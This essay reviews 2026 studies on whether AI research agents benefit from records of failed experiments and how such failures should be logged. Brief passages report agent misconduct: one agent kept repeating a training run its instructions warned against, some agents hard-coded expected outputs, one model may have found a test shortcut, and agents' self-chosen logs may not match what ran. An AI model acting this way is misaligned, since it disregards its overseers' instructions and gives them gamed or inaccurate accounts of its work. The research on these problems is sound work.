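A more accurate forecast helps an agent only if it leads to better choices. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta with an agent that improves machine-learning programs. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, to choose one to run. The model was given the project's earlier programs and their scores. A second version also ran short pilot experiments before choosing.

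The experiments used 20 tasks from AIRS-Bench, a benchmark based on published research. Each task had ten runs, and each run had 24 hours on one GPU. A score of 1 matches the best published result.

| How the agent chose among the candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Comparison by a language model | 0.711 |
| Comparison after pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best | 0.748 |

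The last row is an upper bound rather than a practical method, because Foster and colleagues did not count the time spent running the rejected candidates. Comparison alone achieved about 42% of this maximum gain, and comparison with pilots achieved about 70%. Both versions reached the random agent's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24. The evidence is fairly thin, though. A guided run had about a 59% chance of beating an unguided one on a randomly chosen task, and the confidence intervals only just excluded 50%.

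In separate tests on pairs of candidates, GPT-5 identified the one that eventually led to a better result about 65% of the time by reading alone, and 79% of the time when it could also run pilots under a five-minute limit. The pilots usually trained the candidates in a simplified form, for example with less data. This supports the earlier argument that a small experiment can be worth running even if it never improves the project's main score.

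Foster and colleagues also found that the model chose better when it saw more earlier programs and their scores. When it cited at least five past scores in its written reasoning, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 65% when it cited none, though the cases with more relevant history may have been easier. They left programs with bugs out of the history, so the benefit came from working programs, some with good scores and some with bad ones.

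*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models predict an experiment's score from earlier results in the same project, likewise leaves out experiments marked as failed. These studies therefore don't show whether records of crashes are useful.

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models pick the better of two programs without seeing past results. The models compared 18,438 pairs using the code, the task and a written analysis of the data. The best model was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for always picking the more complex program. Its accuracy fell to 31.1% when it had to pick the best of five programs, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

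Running two programs and comparing their scores on held-back training data identified the one that did better on the final test only 72.2% of the time. A project's records can therefore be wrong about which of two directions was better. Zheng and colleagues still found the predictions useful in an agent that proposed ten programs at each step and ran only the most promising. On five tasks, this agent reached its best results in about a sixth of the time the original agent needed.

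An agent that always runs the proposal with the highest forecast will never discover that it underestimated another one. Ko and colleagues address this in one version of their search by adding a bonus for uncertainty:

priority = predicted gain + β × uncertainty

The number β sets the size of the bonus. With β at 0.1, a proposal with a predicted gain of 0.01 and an uncertainty of 0.4 gets a priority of 0.05, so it beats one with a predicted gain of 0.02 and an uncertainty of 0.1, which gets 0.03. But uncertainty here means doubt about whether the program will crash, not how much its result would improve later decisions.

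After the search chooses a program, the agent runs it only if MLE-World predicts a new best score or has low confidence in its prediction. Ko and colleagues set different thresholds for predicted crashes and predicted successes, because a crash usually takes seconds while a successful run can take hours. Agents guided by MLE-World performed up to 22.1% better on average than the unguided agent and spent less time running programs.

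### A memory made of failures

Hanchun Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, separates failures from successes more directly than the other research-agent studies here. After a failed attempt, a second agent, called the curator, reads the code, logs and output and writes a short record. The record states what the first agent tried, what happened, why it failed and what to try instead. It also classifies the failure by choosing from fixed lists:

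| Field | Some of the possible values |
|---|---|
| Where the failure lies | The implementation, the method, the hypothesis or the measurement |
| How widely it applies | This case only, a range of conditions, or generally |
| How strong the evidence is | Contradicted, partial, inconclusive or unstable |
| What to do next | Retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route |
| Risk | From a minor omission to false progress |

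In the leaf project, the curator should mark the weight-averaging result as an implementation failure and recommend a retry. Before its next experiment, the research agent has to accept or reject each record and explain why.

Wang first tested the records on 38 programming tasks from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark based on published scientific work.

| Help given to the next attempt | Tasks solved | Length of memory, in tokens | Typical total use, in tokens |
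|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | not reported |
| A record of one failure | 14 | 296 | 53,000 |
| Code and errors from earlier attempts, for three rounds | 17 | 1,109 | 56,000 |
| One record summarizing three failures | 18 | 795 | 101,000 |

The records are shorter than the raw code and error messages, but writing them takes extra work. The agent with a summary of three failures used almost twice as many tokens in total as the agent with the raw material. It also had a fourth attempt, and it solved only one more task. A short record would save tokens overall only if several later attempts used it.

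In one task, a record of failed attempts led an agent to change its approach. The agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. It tried three versions of a neural network, and all three ran out of time. The curator treated them as one failed approach and recommended a simple linear model, which passed. The agent that saw only its previous code and errors kept adjusting the network.

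The comparison between failures and successes comes from a harder project on simulating a water current that interacts with waves. Agents first ran test simulations, which produced 43 records of failures and 15 of successes. Other agents then attempted three new problems about the equations used in those simulations. They solved none without records, one with only the successes, and all three with either only the failures or both kinds of record.

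Wang's explanation is that methods that worked on simpler equations often failed on the combined ones, and the failure records showed where. This resembles the Muon case, where past gains were a misleading guide to a new setting. But there were nearly three times as many failure records as success records, and the whole difference in results comes from two problems.

The failure records also contained successes. One included a warning that a setting suitable for smooth waves was far too weak for a steep front, along with a value that worked. According to the agent's log, that value had already worked from exactly the same starting conditions, so the memory contained part of an answer as well as a warning. This overlap doesn't explain the gap, because the agent with only the successes solved that problem too.

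Results from tests outside research are less one-sided. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), an agent completed 61.2% of simulated household tasks without memory, 83.8% with corrections from failures, 86.8% with memories of successes, and 96.3% with both. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) found that lessons from failures alone helped more than lessons from successes alone, and that using both helped most. However, when the memory stored lessons without the evidence behind them, lessons from failures alone also made the agent do worse in the most cases.

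*LabBook* (2026) compared ways for an agent to use its history on a delivery-routing problem. An agent that kept a notebook and could look up any past experiment scored 0.9935. When it could look up only its highest-scoring experiment and its latest one, it scored 0.7936. Showing it every past experiment at once gave 0.8777, so including the failures was not enough without a way to find the relevant ones. The restricted agent also could not choose which successes to read, so the gap between 0.9935 and 0.7936 does not measure the value of failures alone.

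A written warning can also have no effect. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that trained a model for 100 passes through the data at least six times, despite a warning in its instructions that this had failed and should not be repeated. Each time, it reasoned that the circumstances were different. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents misdiagnosed the cause in their summaries of failed visual puzzles, blaming problems such as a click that didn't register, and none of 126 retries succeeded. Wang's rule that an agent must respond to every record addresses the first problem, but it can't correct a wrong diagnosis.

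Finally, Wang tested whether the records helped with a related system of equations, which combined the same kind of current with a different kind of wave. Agents solved none of four problems without records. They solved two when given 30 records from the original project, ten of which were successes, and three when given records from tests on the new system.

With the two sets combined, the agent also solved three problems, but it failed one that it had solved with the old records alone. On another problem, the old records led the agent to a method that had worked for the original waves but amplified errors in the new equations.

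## What happens when research agents are trained on their own research runs?

A record in the prompt helps only while the model can read it. In 2026, several groups instead used research runs to train the model that proposes or carries out experiments. Most of these agents improved, but only one group compared training data with and without unsuccessful runs.

### Imitating every run or only the good ones

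Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, had GPT-5 invent machine-learning tasks and write a simple starting solution for each. They kept the 555 tasks whose code ran. GPT-5 tried up to 256 times per task to improve on the starting solution, and never succeeded on 195 of the tasks. From about 34,000 of these runs, Cai and colleagues kept 17,000 and trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights to imitate them. On MLGym, a benchmark of 13 tasks that range from image recognition to simple games, the models' combined scores rose by 5.7% to 9.1%.

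Much of this gain came from getting code to work. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model produced no valid solution in three attempts at classifying pictures of clothing, and afterwards all three attempts were valid. Training also made models slightly better at abandoning edits that didn't help. Untrained models tended to repeat such edits until they ran out of turns, while trained ones more often tried something else.

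Cai and colleagues also compared a model trained on every run with one trained only on runs that beat the starting solution. The success-only model did better on nine of the 13 tasks and worse on four. If the two kinds of data were equally good, a split at least this favorable to successes would occur about 13% of the time. Some of the nine differences are tiny, and two of the largest look suspicious because the success-only model got every picture right on the image tests CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where even the best published classifiers make mistakes. It may have found a shortcut.

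The filter checked only the best score in each run, so the successful runs could still contain failed attempts. But Cai and colleagues also dropped runs longer than 32,768 tokens, about 35% of the total, which probably included many with long detours. Filtering also leaves fewer runs, so the effect of removing failures is hard to separate from the effect of having less data. The result fits the software experiments, where imitating whole failed runs usually did some harm, but it is weak evidence about research judgment.

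### Learning which experiment to propose

In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) chose training examples by how useful each experiment looked before anyone ran it. Their system combines a language model that proposes experiments with a statistical model that predicts each result and estimates its own uncertainty. One of their rules for ranking proposals takes the predicted result and adds a bonus for uncertainty about it. MLE-World's search also adds an uncertainty bonus, but for uncertainty about whether the program will crash.

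Yu and colleagues built the training data by having a large model run long searches and propose many experiments at each point. The statistical model gave each proposal a priority *a*, and they favored proposals in proportion to e^(ηa), where a larger η favors high priorities more strongly. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, to read the history of the search and write the favored proposals.

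Suppose the leaf project can either test label smoothing at a new strength, with a predicted gain of 0.3 points and an uncertainty of 0.1, or try larger images, with a predicted gain of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.8. If the bonus equals the uncertainty, the priorities are 0.4 and 0.9. If η is 2, larger images get about 73% of the training weight despite their smaller predicted gain.

Like loss masking, this method keeps failed experiments in the history that the model reads. It also relies less on hindsight than filtering for success does, because a sensible proposal can become a training example even if it later fails. Many of the examples were proposals that nobody ran.

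In one version, the model also learns to explain where the project stands before making a proposal. According to one explanation, 15 rounds have passed without improvement and the results differ by only about 0.0002, probably from noise, so the search should change a setting it has not yet explored. About 97% of the explanations in the training data are based on past results in this way, and only 1.3% include the statistical model's numbers.

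Yu and colleagues tested the trained model on Karpathy's autoresearch task, in which an agent edits the training program of a small language model. The table gives the best score after 80 rounds, in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.9965 | 0.9825 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning | 0.9829 | 0.9788 |

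A model with 30 billion weights scored 0.9801. Asking the original model to reason about its experiments helped about as much as fine-tuning it without reasoning. Adding fine-tuning to reasoning improved the score by a further 0.0037, about a fifth of the total improvement. Yu and colleagues report no margin of error for these scores, so some of that gain could be due to luck in the search.

The improvement was in the quality of the proposals. All four versions used the same statistical model to choose which proposals to run, so the test does not show whether the language model got better at choosing among them.

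There is some evidence that the skill learned in this training transfers to new tasks. Yu and colleagues trained a model on searches for better training programs and drug molecules, then tested it on designing antibodies, which was not part of that training. Designs were scored by binding energy, where a more negative number means stronger binding. Across five targets, the untrained model with reasoning averaged −104.4. The trained model averaged −104.7 if its training prompts had included the statistical model's numbers, and −106.9 if they had not. The −106.9 result comes from a single random seed, while the other two are averages over three.

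The trained model seems to have learned how to use a search history more than how to design antibodies. On the hardest target, the version trained with the statistical model's numbers did slightly worse than the untrained model. In its written reasoning, it picked a sequence from the available candidates, whereas a model trained on antibodies built a new one.

Seeing past failures in the history probably helped the model, because it can't tell that a search has stalled if it sees only the successes. But Yu and colleagues did not train a version with the failures removed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

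### Research runs as coding practice

Training on research runs can also improve skills that have little to do with choosing a research direction. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 20 rounds to improve another model's training data, with the rest of the training held fixed. In one task, the agent had to find and repair errors the researchers had planted in the data. In another, it wrote questions and answers to teach newer facts to a model originally trained only on text from before 1931.

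They then trained another model on records of these runs before its final fine-tuning. A comparison model received the same number of training tokens, but none from research runs, and then the same fine-tuning. Training on the runs improved scores on coding tests. The gains were larger for working out a program's input from its output and for repairing software in several programming languages than for two sets of self-contained programming problems.

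Because both models received the same amount of data, the gain must come from what the research runs contained. But the comparison model was trained on neither successful nor failed rounds, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The coding tests specify the goal in advance, so they don't measure research judgment.

AutoDataBench collects data that could help train judgment. After an agent commits to a dataset, but before the training run begins, it predicts how the dataset will affect the model's performance. Yuan and colleagues use these predictions to study whether agents come to understand the effects of their changes. The predictions, paired with the actual results, could also be used to train a model to forecast the results of experiments.

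### When the average idea improves but the best one does not

Reinforcement learning can use every measured result, good or bad. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns written ideas into code and runs the code. They gave it two problems: training a small language model faster and finding a better way to train a model to do math.

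The researchers first used evolutionary search, which does not change the weights of the model proposing ideas. In each round, the model received ideas that had beaten the starting recipe and combined their strengths into new variants. It also received a random sample of all earlier ideas, including poor ones, and proposed something different. Within ten rounds, the search raised math accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that assigned the same problem. It also cut the language model's training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

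Si and colleagues then used the measured results as rewards to train Qwen3-30B. Its ideas improved on average, but its best idea did not. The model converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement, and its reasoning became shorter.

This can happen because ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, while a research project may need only one excellent result. Suppose a safe idea always gives 50% accuracy, while a risky idea has a 10% chance of giving 70% and otherwise gives 45%. Risky ideas average only 47.5%, so training favors the safe one. But a laboratory that tried 50 different risky ideas would have a 99.5% chance that at least one reached 70%.

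Implementation problems can push training in the same direction. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas for the math problem, 84% produced a valid result, but when GPT-5 implemented them, only 42% did, so many of those failures came from GPT-5's code rather than the ideas. If ideas that don't run get zero reward, an idea that would reach 60% accuracy but runs only 42% of the time gets an average reward of about 25%. An idea that reaches only 50% but runs 90% of the time averages 45%, so training would reinforce it more.

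This training included bad results, but the range of ideas still narrowed. Including failures is therefore not enough to improve research judgment if the reward favors safe ideas or doesn't distinguish a bad idea from bad code.

### Rewarding how an experiment is done

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, rewarded an agent for both how it worked and the result it got. They removed a results figure from a published paper, then gave the agent one hour on a seventh of a GPU to reproduce it. Their agent, Faraday, has 27 billion weights and can call Codex, running on GPT-5.5, to write code. They trained it with reinforcement learning on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers.

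A separate Codex judge scored each attempt on whether the figure matched the original, whether the results supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, whether the agent used its computing budget well, and whether it worked honestly. The reward was the average of the five scores. A sound replication that found no effect could still earn about 0.6, with full marks on the last three criteria and none on the first two, while a reward based only on reproducing the figure would give it nothing.

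Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex working alone on 60% of 68 test tasks from papers that applied AI to science. Its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above Codex's. Faraday relied on Codex for coding help, so its lead over Codex probably comes more from directing the work better than from coding better. Falck and colleagues also observed that Faraday more often implemented the mechanism behind a claim instead of hard-coding the expected output, and scaled experiments down more faithfully.

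The evidence is weaker because the same kind of judge supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so Faraday may have learned some of the judge's preferences. Human experts also rated Faraday's work above its rivals', but this finding covers attempts on which the judge had already scored Faraday higher.

Training used weak attempts as well as strong ones, but Falck and colleagues did not test what the weak ones contributed. Replication also doesn't involve choosing a research question, because someone had already picked each direction and obtained a result worth publishing. Faraday could therefore learn to design a good experiment without learning which projects to abandon.

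### Rewards from experiments that nobody ran

Reinforcement learning on research takes a long time because every attempt needs its own experiment. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of these experiments with predictions. A language model of the same kind as the agent reads the task and the finished program, then predicts the program's score. Training compares attempts in groups, as in GRPO, and the researchers run real experiments for only about 10% of the groups.

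They describe the predictor's error as

predicted score = true score + bias + noise

The bias is the error that would remain after averaging many predictions for the same program. In the mathematical analysis, the bound on the gap between the trained agent and the best possible one includes a term that grows with the square of the largest bias, and more training does not shrink this term.

The predictor's bias does harm only when it differs between attempts, for example when the predictor overrates methods that are popular in published papers. If the predictor overrates every attempt in a group by 0.2, subtracting the group's average removes the error.

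Yang and colleagues use results from real experiments to fit a curve that converts predicted scores to real ones, and they refit it as new results arrive. The curve never gives a higher prediction a lower corrected score, so it can fix predictions that are too optimistic overall but can't reverse a wrong ranking. If the predictor ranks label smoothing above larger images, the corrected scores can tie at best, and only a real experiment can reward larger images more.

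They also give more weight to groups with real results when the predictions are poor:

weight = 1 + current squared error ÷ squared error after the warm-up

A group with only predicted results has a weight of 1. If the error has not changed since the warm-up, each real group has a weight of 2, so real groups, which are 10% of all groups, supply about 18% of the total weight. If the squared error grows ninefold, their share rises to about 53%.

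This method made training three to four times faster, and the resulting agents did better than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents with 4 and 9 billion weights also beat open models with 48 and 120 billion on benchmarks outside their training. These scores depend on both choosing an approach and writing code that works, so they don't show how much each skill improved.

In most groups, the agent learns from failures that were predicted but never tested. It can therefore learn to avoid a direction that would have worked. Real experiments provide some protection, because the researchers run every attempt in the groups they select, including attempts that the predictor rated poorly.

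Lin and colleagues instead correct their predictor, which reads records of real experiments, by adding the measured results of a few of the agent's top-rated proposals to those records during training. These results can reveal bad ideas that the predictor rated highly, but rarely good ideas that it rated poorly.

### The comparison that would isolate the effect

To measure what failures contribute, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same papers and successful runs, then add the failed branches of those projects for one copy and an equal number of tokens from more successes for the other. Air Street Press has proposed a similar comparison between training on papers and training on papers plus decision histories, but the histories add data as well as failures. AutoDataBench shows why the amounts of data should match, since research runs can improve a model's coding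 whether or not the failures in them matter.

Finding enough successes would be difficult. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) logged 1,197 trials in which agents tried to improve three training programs. Only 45 trials, less than 4%, produced an improvement that the agents kept, and a success filter would discard the rest. Another 592 ran properly without improving anything, and most of the others crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. Ning and colleagues did not train a model on the log. It could supply the failed branches, but the extra successes would have to come from other projects.

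A third copy of the model should train on failed runs of the same length from unrelated projects, because irrelevant traces helped at least as much as real ones in the maze experiments. Researchers would also need to repeat the comparison for each training method.

The test should use projects unlike those in the training data. Each model would rank possible experiments before seeing any results, and the researchers would then run all of them, including those both models ranked low, to avoid the selective labels problem. One coding agent should implement every experiment, so that a model could not score better just by writing better code. In a separate part of the test, the models would look at stalled projects and decide whether to continue, repair the experiment or change direction.

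Detecting a small improvement would take many choices. Suppose training on failures raised the share of correct choices between two directions from 55% to 60%. A test with the usual 5% significance threshold would need about 1,500 independent choices per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving both models the same choices could lower that number, but choices within a project resemble one another, so the test would still need many projects. If each experiment took an hour on one GPU, running both options for 1,500 choices would take 3,000 GPU-hours.

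No published study appears to have run this comparison. Cai, Saeidi and Behl came closest, but their successful runs could still include failed attempts, and their benchmark scored finished solutions instead of choices made before the results were known.

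## What must a record of a failed exploration contain?

Most logs contain too little detail for a model to learn from failed branches. A log of the leaf project could mark both weight averaging and label smoothing as "failed", although one had a bug and the other was a sound test. A useful record includes why an experiment failed and what else the agent could have tried.

### Why "it failed" is not enough

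An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong, because the test is too weak to detect a real benefit, or because the code is broken. Suppose that 30% of an agent's ideas would work. In 40% of its experiments, broken code makes the result a failure whatever the idea. In another 30%, the code works but the test detects only 30% of real effects, and in the remaining 30% the test detects 80% of them. Both kinds of working test give a false alarm 5% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the idea would work depends on what the record shows:

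| What the record shows | Chance that the idea would work |
|---|---|
| Only that the experiment failed | 23% |
| The code was broken | 30% |
| The code worked but the test was weak | 24% |
| The code worked and the test was strong | 8% |

If records label explorations only as "failed", a model trained on them will underrate ideas that failed because of bugs and greatly overrate ideas that a strong test has nearly ruled out.

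Lee sorts failures into three classes. A methodological failure comes from a flawed approach, such as too small a sample or the wrong statistical test. A substantive null result comes from a sound experiment that finds no effect. A failure is ambiguous if nobody can tell which of these happened. Lee thinks substantive nulls are almost always informative, but that methodological failures are worth publishing only if the mistake is common enough for a warning to help others.

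Lee calls this scheme preliminary and proposes a test of it. Language models would predict the outcomes of clinical trials after reading no records, records of related successes, records of related failures, both kinds, or both kinds with the causes of failure classified. Lee expects predictions to be best with the classified records, and worse with successes alone than with no records. Nobody has yet reported running this test.

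The methodological class is too broad for a research agent because it combines broken code, which needs repair, with weak tests, which need more data. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, treats faulty implementation and running very few samples as separate errors. It also has a category for agents that run the right experiment but draw the wrong conclusion. A record should therefore include the measurements as well as the agent's verdict, so a later reader can correct the verdict.

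Kanke counts a result against a hypothesis only if the agent actually applied the change, the measured value could have risen or fallen, and the result rules out any effect large enough to matter. As in Wang's failure records, a separate label gives the next step, which can be a larger study, one more experiment, a repair, stopping, or no decision.

The leaf project's five-run test, in which label smoothing raised the error by 0.1 points, shows why the size of the effect matters. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the change in error runs from a reduction of about 0.3 points to an increase of about 0.5. The result counts against label smoothing if only a reduction of 0.5 points would matter, but it is inconclusive if a reduction of 0.2 points would matter.

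Even prominent journals often omit this information. In *Prominent medical journals often provide insufficient information to assess the validity*, a study cited by Air Street Press, Hebert, Wright and colleagues (2002) examined 234 articles with negative results from five leading medical journals, mostly published in 1997. Only 70 of the articles (30%) mentioned sample size or statistical power, the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size, and 122 clearly defined a primary outcome. Among clinical trials, 56% mentioned power, compared with 15% of observational studies of risk factors.

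The 30% figure slightly exaggerates the problem, because 73% of the articles gave confidence intervals, which also show what effects a result can rule out. Some authors may also have calculated power without reporting it. But Hebert and colleagues suspect that these journals are a best case.

### Results exist only for what somebody tried

Even a perfect record of every failed experiment would leave out the experiments that nobody ran. Air Street Press gives the example of a laboratory that considers five experiments and runs one. A model trained on many such decisions could learn to predict the laboratory's choices very accurately, but not whether those choices were good, because the rejected experiments have no results.

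Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes a similar problem at a company that made small loans. When the staff approved a loan that a model would refuse, the repayment record shows which of them was right, but when the staff refused a loan that the model would approve, there is no repayment record.

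A research log also lacks the outcomes of experiments that nobody ran. Suppose a model selects the same experiment as a laboratory in 60 of 100 decisions, and 15 of those 60 experiments succeeded. In the other 40 decisions, the model selects an experiment that nobody ran. Its success rate could be as low as 15%, if all 40 would have failed, or as high as 55%, if all 40 would have succeeded. Collecting ten times as many decisions of the same kind would not narrow this range.

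In experiments by Jia and colleagues, the chemists' choice of reactions made a model predict failure too often. The chemists had run almost all their reactions at a pH of 8. The model trained on these reactions correctly predicted the outcomes of 69% of 110 new ones, compared with 79% for a model trained on random reactions. The two models disagreed about 23 of the new reactions. The model trained on the chemists' choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded.

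The new reactions were also random, which gave an advantage to the model trained on random ones. The researchers later ran reactions that only one of the models predicted would work. Both models made such predictions for two ingredients, and for those the model trained on the chemists' choices was right 16 times out of 20, compared with 12 for the other. But for six other ingredients, only the model trained on random reactions made such predictions, and at least one reaction worked for each ingredient.

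A log can also contain a biased selection of problems. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* analyzes 66,000 experiments, mostly on difficult reactions that chemists submitted after their own first attempts failed. Standard methods therefore look less successful in this log than they are in general, because the chemists had already used them to solve many of the easier problems.

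### Running some of the rejected options at random

A laboratory can measure what it has been missing by running some of its runner-up experiments, chosen by lottery. If it knows the probability p that each runner-up would be run, it can estimate the average result of all of them:

estimated average = (1/n) × Σ (result ÷ p)

Here n is the number of runners-up, and the sum covers only those the laboratory ran. Dividing by p lets each result also stand for similar runners-up that were not picked in the lottery. A result with a p of 0.1 counts ten times.

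Weighting matters most when p varies. In this example, a laboratory runs half of its quick runner-ups but only a tenth of its slow ones:

| | Quick experiments | Slow experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-ups | 100 | 100 |
| Probability of running each (p) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Experiments run | 50 | 10 |
| Successes | 5 | 4 |
| Weight of each success (1/p) | 2 | 10 |
| Estimated successes if all had been run | 10 | 40 |

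The success rate is 15% (9 out of 60) without weights and 25% (50 out of 200) with them. The unweighted rate is too low because the laboratory ran few of the slow experiments, which succeeded more often.

The drawback is that the estimate depends heavily on a few results. One more success among the slow experiments would raise it from 25% to 30%. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, show that weighting adds variance in proportion to

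(1 − p)/p × (expected result)²

The factor (1 − p)/p is 1 when p is 0.5, 9 when p is 0.1, and 99 when p is 0.01. Suppose 20% of 1,000 runner-ups would succeed. If the laboratory ran them all, the standard error of its estimated success rate would be about 1.3 points. If p were 0.1, it would run about 100, and the standard error would rise to 4.4 points. To bring it back to 1.3 points, the laboratory would need about 12 times as many decisions, which would mean running more than 1,200 experiments.

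Forecasts can reduce this noise. Dudík and colleagues begin with a predicted result for every option and use the experiments to correct the predictions:

estimate for each runner-up = prediction + (result − prediction) ÷ p

The correction applies only to runners-up that the laboratory ran, and the extra variance now depends on the error in the prediction. If the expected gain is 1 point and the prediction is 0.8, the extra variance when p is 0.1 falls from 9 to 0.36. The estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the probabilities are accurate. A lottery makes the probabilities exact, so poor predictions add noise but no bias.

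*Active Learning with Logged Data* (2018) describes another remedy, which is to cap the weights. This makes the estimate steadier but can bias it. In the example, a cap of 5 would lower the estimated success rate from 25% to 15%.

Weighting cannot help with an option whose probability was zero, such as the bigger model that didn't fit on the leaf project's graphics card. Estimating the probabilities afterwards from an ordinary log is also risky because, as D'Amour points out, people may base decisions on information that nobody recorded.

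Air Street Press suggests that funders set aside a small part of a grant for runner-up experiments, on condition that the laboratory deposits both the decision record and the result. Laboratories would do this where both options are plausible and the stakes justify the cost. But if scientists choose which runners-up to run, the results are again selective. They could instead use their judgment to decide which runners-up enter a lottery, then run the ones drawn at random.

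### Recording a decision before its result

Air Street Press proposes six fields for each decision record. For the leaf project's decision to test label smoothing, they might contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence available at the time | The error is 12.0%. Weight averaging gave 31%, and nobody checked why. |
| Candidates, including those dismissed quickly | Label smoothing, larger images, a bigger model |
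| Expected result, confidence and cost of each | Label smoothing: 0.5-point gain, 40% confidence, 5 hours. Larger images: 1-point gain, 30%, 8 hours. Bigger model: 3-point gain, 60%, too large for the card. |
| Choice and reason | Label smoothing, because it takes less time |
| What happened | The error was 12.1%, compared with 12.0% without label smoothing, over five runs each. |
| How the evidence changed the researcher's view | A gain of more than 0.3 points is now unlikely. Try larger images next. |

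The list lacks two things a model would need. One is the probability of running each option, if the laboratory uses a lottery to choose. The other is evidence that the code did what the researcher intended. Without that evidence, a reader could mistake a bug for a null result.

The researcher has to complete the first four fields before seeing the result. Otherwise, a researcher who sees the 12.1% may remember having had little hope for label smoothing, and a model trained on that account would learn that the failure was obvious in advance. Forecasts entered early can also be checked, because about 40% of the experiments that a researcher gave a 40% chance of success should succeed.

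Air Street Press also wants records to preserve disagreement. If three scientists give an experiment a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of success, their average is the same as if all three had said 50%. But when their estimates differ, the result would reveal much more about whose judgment to trust.

Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a decision from a dated history. *SciΠvot* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, uses points in finished projects where a senior researcher corrected an AI system's plan. Evaluators see the original plan, the corrected plan and the project record only up to that point. This keeps later results out of the evidence, but hindsight can still affect the corrected plan because the case writer reconstructs it partly from the work that followed.

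Registered Reports solve part of the problem for human researchers, because reviewers assess the rationale, methods and analysis plan before the data exists. But this commits researchers to only one plan, and a record of an exploration also has to show when the plan changed, what evidence prompted the change, and which alternatives the researchers rejected.

### Who keeps such records

Human researchers rarely write down their dead ends, and journals have given them little reason to. The *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine*, where Hebert and colleagues' study appeared, published only around 200 papers in fifteen years before closing in 2017, according to Air Street Press. *Ten Points to Improve Reproducibility and Translation of Animal Research* says that reviewers often ask for more control experiments when a finding is negative. A few groups now record decisions as they happen.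 Alasdair Russell's genome-editing group in Cambridge logs its discussions as a branching graph of ideas, including those quietly dropped.

Code histories are easier to collect but incomplete. Gong and colleagues searched about 15,000 papers from four years of the NeurIPS conference and could recover a sequence of research decisions for only 599, or 4%. Of the 13,271 decisions they found, the original researchers kept 76.3%, replaced 12.1% and abandoned 11.5% without a successor. In Ning and colleagues' log of automated experiments, agents kept fewer than 4% of their trials. These figures are not directly comparable because a decision can cover many trials, but the large gap suggests that code histories miss most failed attempts.

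AI agents produce far more complete logs than human researchers do, because almost everything agents do is already text. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that stores the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson for each dead end. The paper's software extracts these entries from conversations between researchers and agents, so nobody has to write a separate report. Agents also produce plenty of failures to record. In 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. But in tests on open-ended tasks, records of failure sometimes kept a capable agent from exploring beyond what earlier runs had tried.

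Agent logs can have gaps where failures occurred. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) reports that identifiers linked every step from proposal to decision for all 1,445 trials, but trials that failed before launch had no recorded code change, and some that crashed had no metric. *XScientist* (2026) keeps bugs and discarded branches in its records, if the agent's software logged them, so a later reader can see whether a metric changed midway or a failed baseline disappeared. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that agents usually choose what to record, and that even a detailed record may not match what actually ran.

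*Negative Result Repository*, a small prototype, shows why the cause of each failure matters. Its developer used a session in which 18 of 21 experiments had failed. The log had one line per experiment, with the code version, score, status and a short description. The prototype extracts the setting that changed and sorts the failures into 11 with no improvement, three that were much worse, two close to the baseline and two crashes. Before a new experiment, it can look up similar failures and recommend whether to proceed.

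These categories mostly describe how bad the result was and seldom explain why. The prototype advises against adding residual connections, a standard neural-network component, and gives them a 0% chance of success because the only attempt crashed. This is the same mistake as rejecting weight averaging because of a bug. The prototype also advises against raising the learning rate, which failed in all four attempts. But six out of seven experiments in the session failed, and at that rate four unrelated experiments would all fail about 54% of the time. The developer acknowledges that the sample is too small for statistics and has not tested the prototype in a running project.

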